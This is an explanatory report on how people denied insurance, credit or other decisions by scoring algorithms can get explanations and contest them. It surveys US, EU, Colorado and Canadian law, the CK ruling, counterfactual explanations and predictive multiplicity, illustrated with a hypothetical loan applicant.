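### What a denied patient could see

A patient in a nursing facility receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage before the insurer stops paying. The notice gives the date coverage will end and explains how to appeal, but the patient gets a detailed explanation only if they appeal. In the Cigna case, Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* lists reasons for denial such as a lack of medical necessity or a coding error.

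| | What the patient learned | What the patient could not see |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | When coverage would end and how to appeal | Whether a forecast influenced the date, which past patients it came from, and any targets for staff |
| PxDx | That the treatment was not medically necessary, or that the claim had a coding error | Whether PxDx had flagged the claim, which diagnoses would have passed, and how long a doctor spent on it |

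XAI could supply only a little of the missing information. A feature attribution for nH Predict might show that a patient's age and type of fracture shortened the forecast. It could not show that a manager wanted staff to follow the forecast, because that instruction is not part of the model. For PxDx, Cigna could simply publish the accepted diagnoses for each procedure. A patient's doctor could then see whether the claim had failed because of a wrong code.

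### Whether a clinician's signature makes a denial clearer

Several states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also prohibits AI tools from relying solely on group data, a rule similar to what A-level students had asked for. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment.

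Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a state law of this kind would probably not have helped Lokken. However, a federal rule that took effect in 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

A signature also does little to explain a decision. Doctors formally made the disputed PxDx denials, and the complaint alleges that California law already required a physician to review each case individually. Patients would have learned from the doctors' names whom to hold responsible, but not what the doctors had considered.

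The written reasons matter more. If a doctor ends coverage on day 17 and writes, "The patient no longer meets the criteria for skilled care," the family can only disagree. If the doctor writes that the patient can now climb four steps and walk 50 metres with a frame, the family and the patient's own doctor can check whether that is true. The record should also state what the software recommended, because the doctor could have looked for even a specific, accurate reason after seeing a forecast of 17 days.

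A regulator could detect this more easily than a family could. If thousands of patients lost coverage on almost exactly the predicted day, the doctors were probably following the forecast, even if each letter looked sensible. The regulator could make that comparison only if the insurer kept both the forecasts and the final decisions.

### Premiums that are accurate but unexplained

Insurers also use models to set prices. A premium is actuarially accurate if it matches the expected cost of insuring people with the same recorded characteristics. If 4% of drivers in a group make an $8,000 claim each year, expected claims are $320 per driver, and adding $120 for expenses gives a premium of $440. If a new model moves a driver to a group in which 6% make such a claim, her premium rises to $600.

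The new price may be correct for the group, but the driver knows only that she must pay $160 more. She doesn't know whether the insurer put her in that group because of her mileage, her address or a mistake in her file. Even if she learned that her address was the reason, she could accept the statistics and still ask why she should pay for her neighbours' accidents.

The nH Predict case also includes a dispute about price. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because their premiums were meant to cover a review process that UnitedHealth did not provide. To calculate the overpayment, the plaintiffs asked for the bids UnitedHealth submits to the federal Medicare agency, which contain the inputs and calculations behind each premium. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from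 suing over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed it to add that defence on 1 September. If the defence succeeds, the regulator's review of the premiums could prevent members from recovering an overpayment, even though they never saw how UnitedHealth calculated the premiums.

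## What the law requires lenders and others to explain

Several laws already entitle people to some explanation of a decision about them. These laws differ in who must explain, when, and how much. Depending on the law, a lender may have to give its reasons for a particular refusal, disclose part of the basis for its decisions, or state only what role an automated system played.

| Law or guideline | Who must explain | When | What the explanation must cover |
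|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The lender | Within 30 days, or on request | The decision: its specific principal reasons |
| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (EU) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a scoring company | On request | The decision, and the rule in outline |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | The lender | On request | The decision, and the logic and risks of the automated processing |
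| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer of a high-risk system | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | The deployer | Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | The system's role |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | The bank or insurer | When its supervisor asks | Much of the basis, but to the supervisor only |

### Specific reasons under US credit law

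Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender to tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either list its reasons in the same notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The duty is the same whether the refusal came from a loan officer, a scorecard or an ensemble of decision trees.

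The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B does not accept as a reason that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, a lender with a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example of a factor the lender must name even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit.

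The commentary also suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then cite the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Both comparisons are easy with a scorecard, but an ensemble of trees has no points for each factor, so Ana's lender would need a substitute such as Shapley values.

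As with Shapley values, the result depends on the comparison group. Compared with the reference applicant, all three of Ana's features count against her. Suppose the lender instead compares her with people who only just passed. Half of them scored 0.75, with low utilisation, a short history and a missed payment. The other half scored 0.76, with high utilisation, a short history and no missed payment. On average, her missed payment now accounts for a shortfall of 0.07 and her utilisation for 0.065. Her short history accounts for nothing, because everyone in the group has one. The lender could defend either calculation, but the letter would list her short history only if the lender used the first.

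The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In September 2023 it said that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the real reason is something else. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of what they bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

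The bureau withdrew its circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. But the act and Regulation B still require specific reasons for refusals, and neither makes an exception for complex models. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on discrimination, but not to the content of refusal notices.

The withdrawal makes it less clear how carefully a lender must check a post-hoc method before copying its output into a letter. The 2022 circular came fairly close to Rudin's position, since a lender that could not validate its explanations would have had to give up the model. A regulator or applicant can still argue for this requirement from the duty to give the actual reasons, but can no longer cite the bureau's own statement of it.

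### Whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation

European law approached the matter through data protection rather than credit law. The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if it needs to for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

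The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and in none of those binding provisions. The recital says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore concluded that the GDPR required at most a general account of how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest.

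The law also left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. In a German case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that the lender made the decision, not SCHUFA.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, rejected that argument in December 2023. In *SCHUFA* it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have had no duty to.

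### The refused phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), often called *CK* after the initials used for the customer. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by a scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), found that she was not creditworthy enough.

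Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her little beyond a score and an explanation that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed that CK had very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

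In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The ruling became final, but D&B added nothing to its answer, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list had five items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
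- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers

The last item was meant to let CK check the others. The Vienna court thought that she couldn't verify D&B's account with anything less, and that without verification any company could give people false information. In 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR required.

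### What the Court of Justice decided

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated mechanism works and of the result it reached in their case. A general description of the system is therefore not enough.

The Court relied partly on comparing translations of the law. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish and Polish ones for "significant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be relevant and useful to the person as well as easy to understand. But it relied mainly on the purpose of the right, because people who do not understand why a system decided against them cannot properly state their view or contest the decision.

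The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

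The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, or say how a company should choose among the many counterfactuals that a realistic model allows.

CK could get the personal data on the expert's list through her separate right to a copy of her data. The Court did not rule on every other item, but it did decide that if the "actual" profile differed from the score D&B had sent her, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual one.

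The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

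This partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false explanations, because a judge may now inspect material that the person cannot see. But the duty to hand material over arises when the company claims that it is protected, so a company that claims no secrecy and sends a clear but false explanation would not trigger it. Someone would have to complain, and the authority would have to use its general power to demand information.

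The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful to the model, which a surrogate's explanation may not be. If Ana's lender had passed on the LIME surrogate's wrong answer about lower utilisation, it would have misdescribed the principles it applied, even if it had used a popular method in good faith.

The Court of Justice interprets the law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to the court in Vienna. By then more than five years had passed since the ruling that CK was entitled to the information.

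### Ana's letter in the United States and in the EU

Under Regulation B, Ana's lender could send her this:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. You recently missed a payment.
> 2. Your balances are high relative to your credit limits.
> 3. Your credit history is short.

The notice would also contain a standard paragraph on discrimination and the name of the agency that supervises the lender. If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require the lender to name the bureau and to tell Ana that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. Regulation B does not require the lender to mention the 0.62, the 0.74 or what would have changed the result.

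After *CK*, a lender in the EU that let its model decide could answer her request like this:

> We refused your application because a computer model estimated your chance of repaying the loan at 62%, and we approve applications above 74%. The estimate was lower because you use a large share of your available credit, your credit history is short and you recently missed a payment. High credit use lowers the estimate more when there is also a missed payment. Low credit use alone would have raised the estimate to 75%, and having no missed payment alone would have raised it to 76%. We would have approved the loan in either case. A longer credit history alone would have raised the estimate only to 68%. You can ask for a copy of your data, tell us if you disagree, and have a member of staff review the decision.

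Ana receives the American letter without having to ask, but the European one contains much more about the rule, including how two of the features interact. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not expressly require lenders to disclose a score or a threshold, but it is hard to give useful counterfactuals without nearly revealing both.

Neither letter contains the evidence that the model predicts well for people with short histories, or the reason for choosing 0.74. If the lender set its threshold high to sell refused applicants a more expensive loan, Ana might argue that this policy was one of the "principles actually applied". But the Court tied that phrase to the way a system uses personal data to reach a result, and the lender could reply that its sales strategy is a separate matter. Ana could not make this argument under Regulation B, which does not contain the phrase.

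### The EU's rule for consumer loans

The GDPR right clearly covers only solely automated decisions and scores that someone else relies on heavily. If a loan officer really weighs Ana's score against other evidence, the lender can argue that the right does not apply. Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive largely closes this gap for ordinary consumer loans. It applies whenever the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

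The borrower can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Such lists don't usually include "risks". The word could be read to include how often the model is wrong, in which case the explanation would have to cover evidence for the rule, though the article does not mention error rates. Because this is a directive, each member state has to write the right into its own law, and the directive requires those laws to apply from 20 November 2026.

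### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that extends beyond credit. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as credit scoring, university admissions, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance. The decision must also affect the person significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the current text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

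Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. It would add little for Ana, since the GDPR would cover her refusal if the model decided and the Consumer Credit Directive would cover it if an officer did. Article 86 could matter more to a university applicant whose file went to a human committee along with an AI score.

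How much that applicant would learn is open to argument. BEUC starts from the reasoning in *CK* that the purpose of an explanation determines its content. People can complain to a regulator about breaches of the AI Act, so BEUC thinks an explanation should let them recognise a breach, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse a request. On this reading, Article 86 would require deployers to explain much of the basis for a decision. The text supports this reading only weakly, because "the main elements of the decision taken" most naturally means the considerations in one case, and a company could describe those without mentioning its validation tests.

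It is also uncertain when the right starts. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. That is still the general date in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and no amendment sets a separate date for Article 86. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and education among the uses affected.

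The postponed sections include the article that classifies a system as high-risk. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but the classification it depends on does not apply for another year. Someone refused in December 2026 could argue that Annex III itself already identifies the systems covered, and a deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

A transitional rule in the same regulation strengthens the deployer's case. The Act will bind operators of high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A lender or private university that installed a model in 2026 and never redesigned it could therefore remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

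### Colorado's move from reasons to roles

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions. It would have required a deployer to give anyone who received an unfavourable decision the principal reasons for it, including how much and in what way the AI system had contributed. The deployer would also have had to state what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from. These rules would have extended something like the credit notice to jobs, housing, education, insurance and other fields.

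The state replaced those provisions two years later. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer whose system materially influenced an unfavourable decision has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, but the act drops the requirement to state the principal reasons.

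A rejected university applicant might therefore be told: "We did not offer you a place. An automated system scored your essays, and the committee considered the score." This notice gives the decision and the system's role, but does not explain what was wrong with the essays or how much the score counted. If she asks for more, the university must give her the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed these on. The university may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so.

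She can also ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The act requires the university to give the reviewer enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, a kind of information it no longer has to give the applicant. The reviewer must not simply default to that output.

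Ana would lose less if she lived in Colorado, because federal law would still entitle her to specific reasons. Her lender could meet both its federal and state duties by adding to the federal notice a short statement that an automated system materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting further information.

Other people would gain little from the act. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are already subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms. Most of its duties also do not apply to hospitals, health insurers and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. These organisations need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, although patients who apply for financial assistance get more detail. If an insurer stopped paying for a Colorado patient's rehabilitation because of a forecast, the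 patient could not use this act to find out about the forecast.

The Attorney General must adopt rules on the content of the notices by 1 January 2027, the day the duty begins. The rules may set standards for describing a system's role and give examples for each sector, so they could make the notices more informative than the act itself requires. Only the Attorney General can enforce the notice duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The act provides $46,190 for the first year, based on an expected need for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

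### Explanations for a supervisor

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats opacity as a risk to the institution. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk management takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to the models, including AI models, that federally regulated banks and insurers use. The supervisor expects these institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, document its data, assumptions and limits, have someone independent review it, and monitor it in use. They must also consider how far people can explain a model's results.

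Ana's letters left out much of this information. If her lender were Canadian, a supervisor could ask it how well the ensemble predicts for people with short histories, who approved the threshold of 0.74, and what alternatives they considered. The supervisor could read a technical answer of several hundred pages, which would be useless to Ana, and could see trade secrets without making them public.

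But the guideline gives applicants no right to the answers, and the supervisor's main concern is whether the institution is sound. The supervisor has a strong reason to look for a model that wrongly approves thousands of borrowers, because that mistake could threaten a bank. Wrongly refusing thousands of people with short credit histories would cost the bank some profit but might never appear as a loss in its accounts.

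## Using an explanation to change or overturn a decision

Ana could accept that the lender was right to refuse her and try to qualify next time, or she could argue that the lender was wrong and ask it to reverse the decision. The first option requires recourse, the ability to obtain a better decision in future by changing one's circumstances. The second requires contestability, the ability to have a past decision reviewed and overturned because it was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote distinguish both from the justification of a system as a whole, which concerns whether a lender may use the model on anyone.

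Developers and deployers are responsible for justifying a system, and they have the expertise and data to do it. Someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself, often against the wishes of the organisation that made the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. They hold that contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review.

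A letter with a single counterfactual will rarely help Ana with both recourse and a challenge, because recourse depends on things she can change, while a challenge depends on information that is false or that the lender has no right to count against her.

### What advice about next time takes for granted

Ana's lender can truthfully tell her that with low utilisation she would have scored 0.75 and got the loan. Barocas and colleagues argue that such a statement is useful advice only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

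Using an explanation to change a decision depends partly on the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose Ana has two credit cards with limits of $5,000 each and owes $3,500 on one and $5,000 on the other, so her utilisation is 85%. She pays off the $3,500 and closes that card to avoid temptation. She now owes $5,000 against a limit of $5,000, and her utilisation has risen to 100%.

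Another assumption is that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that she needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job, lose her years of service and be rejected again. If she waited for a raise instead, she would need a smaller increase than the letter stated, because she would also have been in her job longer.

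Ana might qualify just by waiting, without reducing her debt. Suppose the model treats a missed payment as recent for two years. After that, she would score 0.76 even if her utilisation were still high and her history still counted as short. She would not learn this from a letter about utilisation.

Advice that improves someone's credit can be bad for other parts of her life. Staying in a job to please a lender makes little sense if she needs better health insurance from a new employer. To give advice that suits her, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices.

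Recourse also depends on the model staying the same. Lenders routinely retrain their models, and at 0.75 Ana would be only 0.01 above the threshold. A recession could eliminate that margin while she was paying off her cards. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed.

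Such promises could be expensive. A lender that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $285 on a default would expect to lose $15.50 on each loan it had promised if a recession cut the chance of repayment to 0.70. An expiry date on the promises would limit the loss and still give applicants time to act.

Finally, lenders can approve loans at different interest rates. A lender could tell Ana how to qualify for a loan at 18%, because that loan is more profitable, even though she would accept no more than 9%. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

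### What it means for a decision to be wrong

To contest the refusal, Ana needs a standard by which it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, take this standard from the lender's own aims. They compare the lender's decision with the decisions it would have made if it had known more. In the table, τ is the threshold.

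| Decision | When the lender approves | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | The person will in fact repay | Nobody can know yet |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment given the person's true features x | Unknown, because the lender can only estimate p |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model and x̃ is the file as recorded | Refuse, because 0.62 is below 0.74 |

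"Normatively correct" means only that the decision fits the lender's aim of lending to people who repay. Someone who thinks that aim or the threshold is unjust has to argue on other grounds, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside.

A lender can make every decision correctly by the epistemic standard and still be wrong about most of the people it refuses. If Ana's score is accurate, refusing 100 applicants like her produces 62 normatively incorrect decisions and no epistemic errors, and the lender cannot tell which decisions are the incorrect ones.

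### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find mistakes by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such intuitions. People expect similar applicants to get the same answer, but a counterfactual explanation may show that they would not. They expect a favourable feature to raise the score, but LIME may show that the feature lowers it. They also expect certain facts to settle a case, but the if-then rules that Anchors produces may contradict this.

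On a German credit dataset, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model that refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd, but it doesn't show which decision is wrong. Perhaps the model should have refused both. The model, a decision tree with no limit on its depth, was also poor. It was right 68% of the time, while calling everyone a good risk would have been right about 70%, so such oddities may be rarer in models that lenders use.

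They also construct a case in which the refusal is certainly correct. In lending terms, each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
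| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that someone almost identical, at 0.26, would get the loan. She is right that they should get the same answer and that the model has made a mistake, but the mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26, so correcting it would not help her. At 0.60, LIME would accurately show that raising x lowers the model's estimate. The model has that relationship backwards, yet it decides correctly about everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

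These examples show that a conflict with intuition does not guarantee an error in the applicant's own case, though it can make one more likely. Under Huang and Grote's weaker standard, the lender should review a refusal that turns into an approval when the applicant asks for 38 more, but it does not have to grant the loan.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence warrant reversing a decision: incorrect data, relevant evidence that the model ignored, and disagreement between equally good models.

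Suppose the missed payment in Ana's file belongs to someone else. Her true features are high utilisation and a short history, which the lender's model scores at 0.76. The lender could defend the refusal only by doubting its own model, so it should approve her. Some errors are too small to change the decision. If the lender had instead recorded a long history as a short one, the correction would raise her score only to 0.68, and the refusal would stand.

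Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find errors in the data behind a decision. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers already is. If it tells her instead that a higher income would have been enough, that may be true, but she will not discover the error.

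Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders show applicants their data and give them "what-if" access, which lets applicants run the model on corrected values.

Suppose Ana's file is accurate, but she has savings at another bank that the model does not consider. Out of 1,000 applicants with her features, 620 repay and 380 default. If 60% of those who repay and 20% of those who default have similar savings, then 372 applicants with savings repay and 76 default. The repayment rate among applicants with savings is therefore about 83%, well above the 74% threshold. Any evidence would raise Ana's estimated probability of repayment from 62% to above the threshold if it is at least 1.75 times as common among people who repay as among those who default.

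Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. The lender may have been right about people with Ana's recorded features but wrong about Ana, given her savings. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in medicine. A model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him.

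This kind of evidence is hard to use. Yaojun has to know how diet, iron and his condition are connected. Ana has to persuade the lender that her savings matter, and the lender may have no data on how savings relate to repayment, because it never recorded them.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose 100 applicants each have an estimated 76% chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all and is wrong about 24. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 72% chance of repaying and 50 with an 80% chance. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom 36 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 10 default. It is wrong about 46 people instead of 24, but it earns $1,150 instead of $760 because a default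 costs it much more than a lost customer. More evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but it can hurt applicants as well as help them.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even if Ana's file is correct and complete, another model that is just as accurate on test data could also give her 0.77. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of such competing models with conflicting predictions. If two models each misclassify 15 of 100 applicants, with no overlap, they disagree on 30. The disagreement may come from a choice that nobody considered, such as the random numbers used to start training.

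Such disagreement can be common. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it affects 44% of people in the COMPAS data on reoffending when developers use linear models, and 69% when they use decision trees. But some measures count a person as affected even if only one model in a thousand gives a different prediction. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many competing models can still give the same prediction for most people.

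A better measure for one person is the *conflict ratio* proposed by Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. It is the share of models that are in the minority:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ models approve the person and n₀ refuse. If 70 of 200 equally accurate models approve Ana and 130 refuse her, her conflict ratio is 0.35, and the highest possible value is 0.5. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a few hundred models can give a good estimate, as long as developers vary the training data as well as the settings. When they trained every model on the same data, they missed much of the disagreement.

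Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this ratio estimates a minimum risk of error. At a fixed threshold, only one answer about Ana is epistemically correct. If she should get the loan, 130 of the 200 models are wrong, and if she should not, 70 are. A lender that picked a model at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong.

A high conflict ratio shows that it was risky to rely on one model for her case, which is a good reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to reverse it. It does not mean that her refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the 70 models that approve her are wrong, and she is like the applicant at 0.20 who discovered someone else's undeserved approval.

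### Whether a lender must give way

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) warn of a "crisis in justifiability". If an equally accurate model would approve Ana, the lender cannot justify refusing her on accuracy alone. The paper also reports two replies. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, writing about hiring, argues that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over another that is equally accurate. Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness is a problem only when it shuts someone out everywhere, as it could if every lender bought the same ensemble.

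A lender that approved an applicant whenever any model did would in effect adopt a more lenient policy. Suppose two models each approve 60 of 100 applicants, and 50 applicants are approved by both. Approving everyone accepted by either model would mean 70 loans instead of 60, and the extra ten would go to people about whom the models disagree. Applicants could also search for a favourable model, and someone who trains thousands may well find one. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's features.

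The lender could average the scores instead. The average of 0.62 and 0.77 is 0.695, so Ana would still be below the threshold, but her refusal would no longer depend on which model the lender happened to choose. Meyer and colleagues warn that combining models hides their disagreement, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

Evidence about outcomes can settle some large disagreements between models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tests a procedure called Reconcile, which finds a group of people whom one model scores much higher than another does, then checks what happened to them. Suppose the models give the group average scores of 0.60 and 0.85 for loan repayment, and 80% of the group repaid their loans. The lower scores are clearly too low for this group, so the procedure raises them. In more than 4,500 runs, Reconcile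 finished within seven rounds and nearly always eliminated the large disagreements.

Reconcile might not help Ana. Behzad and colleagues looked for gaps of more than 0.2 that affected at least 5% of people, and the gap between her scores is 0.15. A lender could look for smaller gaps if it had enough data, but it has no repayment records for applicants it refused. The order in which developers reconcile a large set of models also affects the result, so some arbitrariness remains.

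Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers involve a person in cases with high conflict ratios. They link this to the EU's AI Act, which calls for information on a high-risk system's accuracy for "specific persons". *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that leaving unstable cases to human reviewers eliminated the measurable disagreement between models. The reviewers could still disagree with each other.

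Meyer and colleagues found that laypeople also prefer to let a human expert decide when models disagree. Respondents strongly opposed ignoring the disagreement or choosing the outcome at random, although some philosophers consider a lottery the fairest solution. Respondents thought that multiplicity could make individual outcomes unfair, but not that it made the models inappropriate to use.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* suggests that institutions could resolve such ambiguity in favour of the person concerned. This fits criminal justice, where defendants usually get the benefit of the doubt. It is harder to require this of a private lender, which would pay for the extra defaults. But it is reasonable to expect the lender to find out when its models disagree about an applicant and to have someone consider evidence the models did not use.

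### Letting people question the model

Discrimination is harder to detect than a mistake in a file. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, would have needed to know whether a better result would have got him an interview. He would then have had to show that his bipolar disorder explained the result and had little bearing on the job. For a feature such as race, a counterfactual can be enough by itself. Huang and Grote think an applicant who would have got an interview if he had been white may demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if race was not the main reason for it.

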